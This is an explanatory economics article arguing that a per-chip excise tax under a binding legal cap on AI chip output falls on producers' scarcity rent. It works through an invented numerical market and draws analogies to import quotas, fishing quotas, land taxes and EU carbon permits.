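# Who bears an excise tax on AI chips when output is capped by quota

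## Capped chip output, excise taxes and who ends up paying them

An excise tax is a fixed charge on each unit of a good sold. Many countries tax gasoline, cigarettes and spirits this way, and buyers commonly pay much of the tax through higher prices, because the tax leads sellers to supply less. If a law already caps annual AI chip production well below what the industry would otherwise make, economic theory predicts that a tax on each chip will come out of sellers' profits and leave the price buyers pay unchanged.

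### AI chips and the companies behind them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. One of the most common in mid-2025 was Nvidia's H100, at around $30,000 apiece, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The H100 has to run in a data center because of the power and cooling it needs. AI chips typically perform tens to thousands of times better on AI work than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, so a company that wants to train a large model has no good substitute for them.

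Several companies contribute to each chip. Nvidia designs most AI chips, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom designs Google's. The designer pays a foundry, a factory that produces chips to other companies' designs, to make the processor. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan's TSMC, which makes roughly 90 percent of the world's supply, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate production of the memory that sits beside the processor in the same package.

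The finished chips go largely to cloud companies, which run data centers and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out. CNAS puts the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle in 2026 at almost $700 billion, most of it for AI. Chatbot subscribers are a step or two further down the supply chain, so a chip tax affects them only if cloud companies pay more for chips and pass the increase on. Below, "buyers" means the cloud companies, and the price that matters is the one they pay for chips. "Producers", for now, means designers, foundries and memory makers taken together.

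### What a cap would be, and whether one exists

A cap on chip output, or production quota, legally limits how many AI chips manufacturers may make in a given period. The quota is binding if manufacturers would otherwise make more chips than it allows, and slack if they would make fewer anyway. A regulator would first have to decide what counts as one chip, since a new chip may do the work of several older ones.

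The proposals come from people who think advanced AI may be catastrophically dangerous and who see hardware as the easiest thing to control. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, outline a "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing training runs above a set amount of computation. Its regulatory tools include export controls, licensing and production quotas, with rules on how many chips companies may produce or sell. *If Anyone Builds It* contemplates a cap of zero on the production of new AI chips. The AI researcher David Krueger goes further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a blog post from April 2026, which calls for an international agreement to also get rid of existing chips and the factories that make them. Krueger suggests that governments could buy out the companies involved.

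All of them rely on the narrowness of the supply chain, which would leave inspectors few places to visit. The notes to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article on If Anyone Builds It, point out that most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require.

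Other similar-sounding proposals would cap computation rather than chip output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text that would limit training computation and track new chips. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would give companies tradable allowances for computation, on the model of carbon markets. Neither scheme fixes the number of chips that come onto the market, as the tax argument requires.

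No global cap on chip output is in force as of early December 2026, and none looks close. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that talks on AI between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping earlier in the year ended with nothing signed. In September Trump rejected even a slowdown in frontier AI development, saying America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed a slowdown conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may be out of reach.

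Existing controls govern where chips go. A US rule from November 2026 gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers warrant extra safeguards (Wang 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*). An earlier US rule, since withdrawn, used a numerical threshold instead. It let most US trading partners each order up to 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027 before needing a further kind of license, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. That threshold limited each country's imports, but Nvidia could still make as many chips as it was able to and sell them elsewhere.

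In the short run, physical limits on chip production act somewhat like a quota. The CNAS analysts describe AI chip production as "effectively capped" by what a few cautious companies invested over the past few years. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive put demand at about three times what the company could produce, and a new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. A legal quota stays where the law sets it, but these limits ease over time if companies expect to profit from adding capacity, and a tax can weaken that expectation.

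### Who hands over the money and who is worse off

Here, an excise tax is a fixed dollar amount per chip, whatever the chip's price, while an ad valorem tax is a percentage of the price. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) discusses the companies' agreement to pay the US government 15 percent of revenue from some sales to China. That payment works like an ad valorem tax. American lawmakers use "excise" for both kinds, so a tax called an excise in a bill may be either one.

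Every tax law makes someone legally liable for sending the money to the government. The incidence of the tax is who ends up worse off because of it, and by how much, whoever hands the money over. In Germany, for example, bookmakers have since 2012 had to remit 5 percent of what German customers stake on online sports bets. Kasinger (2023), in *Shrouded sin taxes*, compared betting odds inside and outside the German market, across 68 bookmakers and more than 80,000 sports events, and estimated that bettors bear 76 percent of the tax on average.

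Economists measure the buyers' share by pass-through, the rise in the buyers' price for each dollar of tax. When many sellers compete and each takes the market price as given, pass-through depends on two numbers. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1 percent, written as a positive number. Then

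pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Let S be the supply elasticity, D the demand elasticity, t the tax, and r the resulting rise in the price buyers pay. Buyers cut their purchases in proportion to D × r. Sellers collect r more per unit but owe t in tax, so they keep t − r less and cut output in proportion to S × (t − r). The market clears only if the two cuts are equal. Setting D × r = S × (t − r) and solving for r/t gives the formula r/t = S/(S + D), which is exact for very small taxes and a good approximation for moderate ones. The result is the same if the buyer has to send in the tax instead, because the same two cuts would still have to match.

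The side of the market that responds more to price pays the smaller part of an excise tax. Suppose an ordinary good sells for $100, with a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, and is taxed at $3 a unit. Pass-through is 2/(2 + 1), so buyers pay two thirds of the tax. Their price rises 2 percent to $102, and they buy 2 percent less. Sellers keep $99, which is 1 percent less than before, and with an elasticity of 2 they also offer 2 percent less.

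With fixed supply, the same good sells for $100, but sellers cannot or may not produce more than a set number of units, and they would still sell all of them at a somewhat lower price. The supply elasticity is zero, so pass-through is 0/(0 + 1) = 0. Buyers still pay $100, and sellers keep $97 after the tax. A seller who tried to charge $103 would lose customers, because buyers want exactly the available quantity at $100 and less at $103. The seller accepts $97 rather than be left with unsold stock.

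At the opposite extreme, sellers will supply any quantity at a price that just covers their cost, and none at a lower price. Supply is then infinitely elastic, pass-through is one, and buyers pay the whole tax.

One of Kasinger's findings does not fit the formula. Bookmakers that left the tax out of their posted odds and deducted it later passed on about 90 percent of it, while those that included it from the start passed on only 16 percent. Under the standard theory, there should be no such gap, because buyers respond to the full price however the seller displays it. Bettors apparently do not always do so, but a cloud company placing a multibillion-dollar chip order can be expected to take the tax into account either way.

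### A market with invented numbers

The same small example appears throughout. Its numbers are invented for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of Nvidia's costs or real chip prices.

Let P be the price of a chip in thousands of dollars and Q the number of chips sold in a year, in millions. Demand follows P = 70 − 5Q. The keenest buyers would pay almost $70,000 for a chip, and the price must fall by $5,000 for each additional million chips sold. Marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip, is 10, or $10,000, at every level of output. All chips are alike, and sellers take the price as given. The price-taking assumption fits an industry with one dominant designer rather poorly, but it keeps the first steps simple. Dropping it later changes some of the results.

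Without a cap, competition pushes the price down to marginal cost, because at any higher price some seller could gain by making another chip and selling it slightly cheaper. Setting 70 − 5Q equal to the marginal cost of 10 gives Q = 12, so producers make 12 million chips a year and sell them at $10,000 each.

Now a law caps output at 4 million chips. The cap binds because producers would otherwise make three times as many. Even without a tax, the price rises from $10,000 to $50,000, the level at which buyers want only 4 million chips (70 − 5 × 4 = 50). Everyone who values a chip at between $10,000 and $50,000 goes without. Each chip still costs $10,000 to make, so it sells for $40,000 more than its marginal cost. That gap is the scarcity rent, which totals $160 billion a year over 4 million chips.

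The cap also changes the elasticity of supply. Without it, supply is infinitely elastic, so buyers bear all of a tax of 5 per chip. The price rises from 10 to 15, and sales fall from 12 million to 11 million. Under the cap, sellers cannot lawfully make more chips than the quota at any price, and at a price of 50 they have every reason to make as many as it allows.

### The 2026 arguments over taxing AI

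The uncapped example is close to what most people have had in mind in the American debate over taxing AI, which grew loud in the summer of 2026. The debate began mostly with the "compute tax", a levy on computing power, whether on the chips and data centers themselves or on their use. The economist Brian Albrecht opposed it in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), in the newsletter Economic Forces. Albrecht argued that compute goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else, so taxing it raises the cost of everything downstream. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, added that these costs accumulate from one stage of production to the next. The think tank ITIF objected in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that the tax would make AI more expensive to deploy whether the government charged data centers or their customers.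 ITIF is right that the choice of taxpayer makes no difference, but whether the cost rises at all depends on supply.

In August, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff under Senator Ron Wyden, proposed ending several tax breaks for new data centers and charging their operators a low single-digit percentage of gross receipts. The staff call this an excise tax; in the terms used here it is ad valorem. Days later Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a per-unit tax of one cent on each kilowatt-hour that larger data centers consume. By then Representative Greg Casar had proposed a tax on tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. Leddy describes both bills in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. By October Ramzanali (2026) had listed *34 Ways to Tax AI* for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy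 group at Vanderbilt University. Two of the 34 fall on chips: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips.

Supporters tend to assume that whoever owes the tax also bears it. Wyden's staff expect the largest cloud companies to bear most of the data center tax because those companies are doing most of the building. Ramzanali, in the heading for chip taxes, lists data center operators, importers and exporters as the payers. These parties would owe the tax, but in a market where supply can shrink, they could recover some or all of it from their customers, as critics predict.

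Supporters and critics of a compute tax agree that it would slow automation. Albrecht, a critic, quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who favors the tax as a way to "slow down automation", and accepts that it would have that effect. But a tax on chips slows automation only if it reduces the number of chips in use, and that reduction also raises their price. Neither side considers a market in which the law already fixes the number of chips. In that market, a tax below a certain level would not slow automation further or raise the price users pay. Some of the critics' other objections would still apply under a cap, including Albrecht's doubt that a legislature can define taxable compute without either missing most of it or taxing every laptop.

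Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, come closest to addressing the capped case. They hold the usual view that taxing something yields less of it, and they expect the cost of a token tax to spread through the economy. They make an exception for windfall profits, because "taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact." They worry, however, that today's tax system has trouble capturing windfalls. The $40,000 gap in the example is a windfall because the law created it and no producer had to invest anything to earn it. A tax collector would only have to count chips to capture part of it.

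## Why a tax under a binding cap lowers producers' rent

At a cap of 4 million chips, buyers in the example pay $50,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to make. A tax can come out of that $40,000 gap without changing the price or the number of chips if a few conditions hold.

### Scarcity rent and the shadow value of the cap

The $40,000 gap is the scarcity rent. Competition would normally close it, but the cap makes chip number 4,000,001 illegal.

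Macmillan's *Controlling Quantities*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes the same gap in New York's taxi trade, where drivers need one of a limited number of licenses. The chapter simplifies the system to a limit of 8 million rides a year. Passengers want 8 million rides at a fare of $6, and drivers would provide that many for $4. The fare is therefore $6, and the $2 difference is rent. Cheaper gasoline would make the licenses more valuable, but passengers would still pay $6 because the number of rides would not rise.

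The shadow value of the cap is what permission to make one more chip would add to a seller's profit. A small seller would spend $10,000 to make the chip and sell it for $50,000, so the permission is worth $40,000, the same as the scarcity rent. It is worth less to a seller so large that its extra chip lowers the price of all its others. *Quotas in General Equilibrium* (Baqaee and Sangani, 2025) proves a version of this for a whole economy of competitive firms. In its model, quota holders' rent equals the value of loosening the quota slightly, and is zero if the quota does not bind.

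Under the cap, the supply curve is flat at $10,000 up to 4 million chips and then vertical, because further chips are illegal at any price. A tax of $25,000 raises the flat part to $35,000, which is what a seller now needs to cover both manufacture and tax. The vertical part stays at 4 million chips, and demand crosses it at $50,000 both before and after the tax.

### The argument in five premises

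Written out in full, the argument is as follows.

1. The cap fixes total output. Producers would otherwise make more than 4 million chips, and nobody makes chips in secret.
2. Demand at that output fixes the price. Buyers want exactly 4 million chips at $50,000, and the tax does not change what a chip is worth to them.
3. Sellers take the price as given and charge what clears the market. No seller is big enough to gain by holding chips back.
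4. The tax covers every unit, so nobody can avoid it by trading some other chip.
5. The after-tax price still covers marginal cost. In the example, this is true of any tax up to $40,000.

Therefore, the price that buyers pay does not move.

The first premise depends on the others. The cap limits output but doesn't require sellers to reach it, so a tax could in principle lead them to produce less. Let K be the cap, P(K) the price at which buyers want exactly K chips, c the marginal cost and t the tax. A seller who takes the price as given earns P(K) − c − t on each chip. If that amount is positive, sellers gain from each additional chip up to the cap, so they make all K. The market then clears only at P(K), which does not depend on t.

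The tax does not change the price, P(K), so the rent that producers keep, P(K) − c − t, falls by a dollar for every dollar of tax. Pass-through is therefore zero. The elasticity formula gives the same result for very small taxes, but here it is exact for every tax up to the full scarcity rent.

Many countries charge a tariff on goods imported under a quota, so import quotas are a real case of a tax under a cap. David Skully of the USDA Economic Research Service gives the importer's rent per unit as the domestic price minus the world price and the tariff. This is the expression above, with the world price in place of marginal cost. Boughner, de Gorter and Sheldon, in *The Economics of Two-Tier Tariff-Rate Import Quotas in Agriculture*, call such a tariff "redundant" when the quota is what limits trade. The tariff then has no effect on the domestic price and only determines how the treasury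 and whoever collects the rent share the gap between the domestic and world prices.

Many governments also cap the yearly fish catch and divide it into quotas that boats can trade. Salgado and Chávez (2015), in *Using Taxes to Deter Illegal Fishing in ITQ systems*, argue that because the supply of quota is completely inelastic, quota owners bear all of a tax on processed fish and the tax causes no loss of efficiency. They take the price of processed fish as given, so their model cannot show that fish buyers escape the tax, but it does show that the tax lowers the value of quota.

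In a simulation of Chile's red shrimp fishery, a 7 percent tax raises the price of quota by 19 percent because the revenue pays for enough inspection to stop illegal fishing. Without the tax, boats could exceed their quotas by more than 100 percent, and quota is worth more when boats have to respect it. The first premise therefore depends partly on enforcement. If chip makers could easily exceed their cap, there would be less scarcity rent to tax.

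### A tax of $25,000 per chip

Suppose the government taxes each chip at $25,000 while the cap stays at 4 million. The seller still collects $50,000 per chip, pays $25,000 in tax and $10,000 in production costs, and keeps $15,000. That is less than the $40,000 it kept before the tax, but more than it would earn by not making the chip. Producers therefore still sell all 4 million chips, so the price stays at $50,000.

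The tax cuts producers' rent across the industry from $160 billion a year to $60 billion, and the treasury collects the $100 billion difference. The shadow value of the cap also falls. Permission to make one more chip now adds only $15,000 to a small seller's profit after the tax on that chip.

| | Buyers' price | Chips made | Rent producers keep, per chip | Rent producers keep, total | Treasury |
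|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no tax | $10,000 | 12 million | none | none | none |
| No cap, tax of $25,000 | $35,000 | 7 million | none | none | gains $175 billion |
| Cap, no tax | $50,000 | 4 million | $40,000 | $160 billion | none |
| Cap, tax of $25,000 | $50,000 | 4 million | $15,000 | $60 billion | gains $100 billion |
| Cap, subsidy of $10,000 | $50,000 | 4 million | $50,000 | $200 billion | pays $40 billion |

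The cap still greatly reduces what buyers gain from the market. Economists measure this gain by consumer surplus, the difference between what each unit is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays, added up over all units sold. Without a cap, the most valuable chip is worth almost $70,000 to its buyer, the last one sold is worth $10,000, and every buyer pays $10,000. The surplus is the area of a triangle with a height of $60,000 and a base of 12 million chips, or $360 billion a year. Under the cap, the triangle shrinks to a height of $20,000 and a base of 4 million chips, or $40 billion.

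The cap therefore costs buyers $320 billion a year. Half of that is the extra $40,000 they pay for each of the 4 million chips they still buy. The other half is the value above the old price that they would have gotten from the 8 million chips the cap prevents. Adding the tax costs them nothing more, because they buy the same number of chips at the same price and their surplus stays at $40 billion. Without the cap, the same tax would have cost them $237.5 billion.

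If one law introduced both the quota and the tax, buyers would see the price of a chip rise from $10,000 to $50,000, with a $25,000 tax on the invoice. They could blame the tax for more than half the increase. Repealing the tax would leave the price at $50,000, and producers would regain the $100 billion.

### Subsidies and the gas tax holiday

A subsidy under the cap raises producers' rent, just as a tax lowers it. Suppose the government tries to help chip buyers by paying producers $10,000 for every chip they sell. Without a cap, producers would make more chips and the price would fall. Under the cap they cannot make more, so the price stays at $50,000 and their rent rises by $10,000 to $50,000 a chip. Giving the money to buyers instead does not help them either. If every buyer gets $10,000 back on each chip, buyers will bid the price up to $60,000 for the same 4 million chips and still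 pay $50,000 after the rebate. Either way, the government spends $40 billion and producers receive all of it.

Economists made this argument in 2008, when Senators John McCain and Hillary Clinton proposed a summer holiday from the federal gasoline tax. The New Republic's *What Tax Holiday?* quotes the economist Dean Baker, who started from the oil industry's statement that its refineries were running at full capacity. Baker reasoned that if a fixed amount of gasoline is entering the market, the price depends on demand, so the oil companies keep the money from a tax cut. Mother Jones' *It's a Boondoggle* (2008) called it "Econ 101" that cutting the tax raises the pretax price by the same amount. Burman, in *Clintonomics on the Gas Tax Holiday*, granted that the government could force the pump price down with price controls, but noted that the controls of the 1970s had led to shortages.

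The evidence on gasoline does not fit the argument well. The Cato Institute cites a study of state gasoline taxes that found them "fully passed through to consumers regardless of season or capacity utilization." If refinery capacity limits worked like a binding cap, pass-through should have dropped when refineries were busiest.

There are two likely reasons why it did not. A refinery near capacity can usually produce a little more, while a chip maker at a legal limit is not allowed to. Also, a single state is a small part of a large market, so when it raises its tax, suppliers can sell elsewhere until the price in that state rises enough to cover the tax, even if the country as a whole has no more gasoline. *On Capturing Oil Rents with a National Excise Tax* draws the same distinction between the world and a single country. Because the amount of oil in the ground does not respond to price,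 a permanent tax on all of it would fall entirely on suppliers, but the supply available to one country can respond. The chip result likewise depends on the tax and the cap covering the same market.

### Why sellers do not simply add the tax to the price

Businesses often pass on their costs, so many people will still find the result hard to believe. In an ordinary market, sellers can pass on a tax because it leads them to supply less, which raises the price.

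Under the cap, the tax does not make chips scarcer. Adding the whole tax to the old price would give $75,000, and no buyer in the example will pay more than $70,000 for a chip. Adding just $5,000 would cut demand to 3 million chips and leave a million unsold. Each of those would earn its owner $15,000 after tax at the old price, so some owners would sell at that price. If buyers would take all 4 million chips at $55,000, sellers would have had reason to charge that before the tax.

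This argument assumes that before the tax, sellers were charging the highest price at which the full quota would sell. Sometimes they charge less. Suppose chip makers hold the price at $40,000 to stay on good terms with large customers. Buyers then want 6 million chips, but only 4 million are available, and the makers decide who gets them. A tax of $25,000 might well lead the makers to raise the price. It could rise to $50,000 with no change in output, and buyers would then pay $10,000 of the tax. At any higher price, some chips would go unsold.

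That is a real possibility in the chip industry. If demand is about three times what TSMC can produce, as its chief executive said in 2025, TSMC is presumably charging less than buyers would pay. A legal cap that lasted for years would give sellers time to raise prices with or without a tax. People might blame an early tax for an increase that would have happened anyway, or the tax might make it happen sooner.

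### The comparison with a tax on land

Economists have long made the same argument about land. Adam Smith, in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), observed that Britain's land tax did not reduce the quantity of produce and so could not raise its price. Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), held that a tax on rent would fall wholly on landlords.

Ricardo's reasoning differs from the argument about chips, however. He imagined three grades of land that yield 180, 170 and 160 quarters of wheat for the same labor. The worst land in use earns no rent, so a tax on rent doesn't fall on it, and the cost of growing wheat there determines the price of all wheat. In the chip example, every chip earns the same rent, and the price depends on what buyers will pay for a fixed number of chips. The economist E. R. A. Seligman, whom *The ABC of taxation* quotes, came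 closer to this when he wrote that ground rent is "fixed solely by the demand of the occupiers." He concluded that a landlord freed from the tax would go on charging the same rent. Baqaee and Sangani make the link between quotas and land explicit by treating a quota mathematically as if it were an extra factor of production in fixed supply.

Land also provides a test of the theory. If a landlord cannot pass on a permanent tax, buyers will expect to bear it and will offer less for the land. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a tax of $1,000 a year should lower the price of a plot by $25,000. Denmark merged many of its municipalities in 2007, which raised land taxes in some places and lowered them in others. Høj, Jørgensen and Schou (2018), in *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation*, found that house prices moved by the full amount the theory predicts, so the owner at the time of the change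 bore all of it.

In *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* (2024), Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding studied the same reform and found no effect on house prices. They compared repeat sales of homes in neighboring municipalities, using a longer period and a different statistical method than the earlier work. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out full price adjustment unless buyers discount the future at 8 percent a year or more, and most estimates of the discount rate for housing are between 2 and 5 percent.

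The two studies cannot both be right about the size of the effect. But even if Nielsson and colleagues are right, their suggested explanation is consistent with the basic theory. Denmark regulates rents, and the most common forms of rent control let landlords add tax increases to the rent. If a tenant's rent is below the market rate, it can rise, so the landlord can pass on the tax even though the amount of land is fixed. Nielsson and colleagues have no direct data on rents, so this explanation is a conjecture.

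This works like the earlier example of the $40,000 chip, except that a regulator holds the price down instead of the seller. Long-term supply contracts could have the same effect on chip buyers for a while. If a contract fixes the price below the market price and lets the chip maker add any new tax, the buyer will pay the tax until the contract ends.

### Research and better chips

The most serious objection to the result concerns the long run. Chip companies fund their heavy research spending from the difference between the price of a chip and the cost of making one more. If the government takes most of that difference, the next generation of chips may come late or not at all. The cap doesn't prevent this because it fixes only the number of chips producers make, not their quality.

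How much a tax discourages research depends heavily on its form. Suppose a designer permitted to make 1 million chips a year is considering research that would make each chip worth $10,000 more to every buyer. With no tax, the research would bring in an extra $10 billion a year. With an excise tax of $25,000 a chip, it would still bring in an extra $10 billion, because the tax per chip would not change. An ad valorem tax of 50 percent also raises $25,000 on a $50,000 chip, but it would take half of the added value, leaving the designer with an extra $5 billion. Adam Smith noted the same difference in land taxes. A fixed assessment did not discourage landlords from improving their land, while a tax that rose with the rent would give the sovereign, "who contributed nothing to the expense," a share of the profit.

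A cap on the number of chips favors better ones. Baqaee and Sangani mention earlier research showing that a quota raises the price of high-quality goods by a smaller percentage than the price of cheap ones. Suppose a basic chip costs $10,000 to make and a better one $20,000. In a competitive market without a cap, the better chip sells for twice as much. If the cap adds $40,000 of scarcity rent to each, they sell for $50,000 and $60,000, so the better chip is only 20 percent more expensive. An excise tax of $25,000 per chip leaves these prices unchanged, since the tax and the remaining rent still add up to $40,000. If the cap and the tax instead applied to computing power, a chip twice as fast would use up twice as much of the cap and incur twice the tax, which would remove much of the reward for making it faster.

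An excise tax on each chip does not discourage a company from improving a chip it would sell anyway, but it can discourage the company from staying in the market. Suppose a designer sells 1 million chips a year and must spend $20 billion a year on the next generation or lose all its customers to rivals. Before the tax, its chips earn $40 billion a year, so the spending is worthwhile. After the tax, they earn $15 billion, and the designer does better to quit. Other companies may take over its share of the cap. The world would then still get the 4 million chips a year that the cap allows, but from fewer designers, and the chips would perhaps be a generation behind.

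Ricardo noticed the same difficulty with land. Much of what a farmer pays as rent is payment for barns and other improvements, and Ricardo argued that a tax on that part would keep landlords from building until the price of produce rose enough to cover the tax. Some of the $40,000 per chip is likewise a return on past engineering, not a result of the cap, and companies will not keep doing engineering that earns no return.

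The cost of replacing factories raises a similar problem. The $10,000 marginal cost is the cost of making one more chip in an existing plant, and plants wear out. If each chip's share of the cost of a new plant were another $10,000, the seller's $25,000 after tax would cover both costs. If that share were $20,000, the seller would be $5,000 short on every chip. Owners would then run their existing plants until they wore out but not replace them all, so output would fall below the cap and the price would rise. In the long run, the fifth premise has to hold for the full cost of staying in business.

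The fisheries literature is divided over how much this matters in practice. *Long-term industrial equilibrium in an ITQ managed fishery* (Hannesson, 1996) finds that a tax that takes back a share of every firm's quota each year is neutral in the long run. *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* (Anderson, Arnason and Libecap, 2010) argues against auctioning fishing rights because rents depend on the innovation and investment of the people who fish. Chips are surely closer to the second description, since almost all of a processor's value comes from engineering. The safest target for a tax is therefore the part of the gap between price and marginal cost that appeared when the cap was imposed, which could be much less than the whole gap.

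Buyers do not necessarily lose much when an improvement fails to arrive. If research makes every chip worth $10,000 more to every buyer, then under the cap the price rises by $10,000 and sellers collect the entire gain. If instead research makes every chip worth 20 percent more, the buyers who value chips most gain more than they lose to the higher price, and consumer surplus rises from $40 billion to $48 billion. A tax that prevented that research would cost buyers $8 billion a year without raising the price of a chip. Those who want a cap because they fear advanced AI might count the slower progress as a benefit.

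## When a tariff and a quota have the same effect

Under competition, an import quota has the same effect on price and quantity as a tariff (a tax on imports) of the right size. This also explains why buyers don't bear a chip tax under a binding cap. The cap in the example already works like a tax of $40,000 a chip, so an actual tax of $25,000 replaces part of it without raising the price they pay.

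### Bhagwati's equivalence

Jagdish Bhagwati's 1965 essay "On the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas" is the standard statement of this equivalence. When a country limits imports of a good with a quota, the price its buyers pay rises above the price at which foreigners supply it. The difference is called the quota's implicit tariff, because an actual tariff of that amount would create the same gap.

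The equivalence holds in both directions. If a government replaces a tariff with a quota equal to what the country was importing, the quota's implicit tariff will equal the old tariff. If it replaces a quota with a tariff equal to the quota's implicit tariff, imports will stay at the old quota level. In both cases, the domestic price and domestic producers' output don't change.

The equivalence holds in both directions only if home producers, foreign suppliers and holders of import licenses are each too small to influence the price. A follow-up, *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968), shows how it fails when an importer or a foreign supplier has a monopoly.

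A supply and demand diagram like the one in Bhagwati (1978), *Anatomy of Exchange Control Regimes*, shows why a tariff and a quota can have the same effect. A tariff raises the whole foreign supply curve, so buyers import less. A quota leaves the curve where it is but cuts it off at the permitted quantity. If the quota equals the quantity imported under the tariff, buyers pay the same price under either policy.

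The two policies differ in who gets the money, which the diagram shows as a rectangle with the price gap as its height and the quantity imported as its width. Under a tariff, the government collects this amount as customs revenue. Under a quota, whoever holds the licenses keeps it as profit.

### From imports to chips

The result is about imports, but the same reasoning applies to domestic production. Suppose the country in the example made no chips and imported them from foreign factories that would supply any number at $10,000 each. Demand for imports would be P = 70 − 5Q. An import quota of 4 million would raise the price to $50,000, and the implicit tariff would be $40,000. These are the same numbers as under the production cap, with the foreign price in place of marginal cost, an import license in place of permission to make a chip, and a tariff in place of the excise tax.

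An import quota is more complicated to analyze when the country also makes some of the good itself. The country's demand for imports is what its buyers want minus what its own producers supply, and a higher price changes both. Home producers also receive the higher price without needing a license. A cap on all production is simpler because it leaves no producers outside the quota.

### Three ways to arrive at 4 million chips

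A quota right is permission to make one chip under the cap. If companies can buy and sell these rights, each right has a market price. A producer that received its rights for free still gives up that price when it uses one, because it could have sold the right instead.

Three policies then lead to the same output and price. In the first row of the table, there is no cap, and sellers need $50,000 per chip to cover the $10,000 marginal cost and a $40,000 tax. At that price, buyers want 4 million chips.

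| | Buyers' price | Chips made | Tax per chip | Value of a quota right | Treasury receives | Holders of rights receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40,000, no cap | $50,000 | 4 million | $40,000 | no rights exist | $160 billion | nothing |
| Cap, no tax | $50,000 | 4 million | none | $40,000 | nothing | $160 billion |
| Cap, tax of $25,000 | $50,000 | 4 million | $25,000 | $15,000 | $100 billion | $60 billion |

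In every row, the tax and the value of the right add up to $40,000. To see why, let v be the market price of a right, and as before let P be the buyers' price, c the marginal cost and t the tax. A producer that buys a right, makes a chip and pays the tax earns P − c − t − v. If that were positive, producers would want more rights than exist and would bid up their price. If it were negative, nobody would buy a right, and the price would fall. The market for rights therefore settles where

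t + v = P − c

or, in words, tax + value of the right = price − marginal cost. The right-hand side is the implicit tariff. The cap holds it at $40,000, so each extra dollar of tax lowers the value of a right by a dollar, until the right is worth nothing at a tax of $40,000.

Without a cap, v is zero and cannot fall, which is why the price then rises by the full amount of the tax.

Outsiders can rarely observe a company's marginal cost, but if rights trade openly, anyone can look up their price. That makes it possible to compare the theory with markets that have tradable rights.

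### Adding a carbon tax to a carbon cap

The European Union's emissions trading system is one such market. Power stations, factories and airlines need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the number of permits limits total emissions. The permits are quota rights, and the marginal abatement cost, which is the cost to a company of avoiding one more tonne, corresponds to price minus marginal cost.

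Fankhauser, Hepburn and Park (2011), in *Combining multiple climate policy instruments*, derive what happens when a government also taxes all of the capped emissions. A small company cuts its emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost as much as emitting it:

marginal abatement cost = carbon tax + permit price

Companies respond only to the sum of the permit price and the tax, so total emissions depend only on that sum. A cap that fixes total emissions therefore fixes the sum, and the permit price must fall by the full amount of the tax. If permits trade at €30 and the government adds a tax of €10, permits will drop to €20. Companies still pay €30 a tonne in total and emit as much as before.

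A subsidy for each tonne that companies avoid emitting has the same effect, because a company gives up the subsidy for each tonne it emits. Fankhauser and colleagues report that studies of support for renewable energy consistently find lower permit prices. But those studies mostly rely on models of electricity markets, so they are weaker evidence than an observed fall in prices.

Fankhauser and colleagues write that the one-for-one result may be obvious to economists but is not intuitive to many policymakers. Governments often present a carbon tax as a way to cut emissions further, even when a cap already covers the same companies. A government would make the same mistake if it taxed chips to slow AI further when a binding cap was already in place.

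### Britain's charge and the waterbed

Several European countries have added carbon taxes on top of the EU permit system. Britain's is probably the best known. In 2011 the government announced a minimum carbon price that would start in April 2013 at around £16 a tonne and rise to £30 by 2020, according to HM Treasury (2011). Power generators had to pay a charge on top of the cost of their EU permits to bring the price up to this minimum. By 2016 the charge was £18 a tonne, and the government had frozen it at that level until 2020, as Evans (2016) reported in *Factcheck*.

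British power stations cut their emissions sharply. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2019) examines how that affected total emissions in the EU system. If the cap was fixed, total emissions did not change. Generators that burned less coal needed fewer permits, so the permit price fell, and companies elsewhere bought the spare permits and emitted more. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one side of a waterbed makes the other side rise. With a fixed cap the effect is 100 percent, meaning that emissions elsewhere rise by as much as demand for permits falls.

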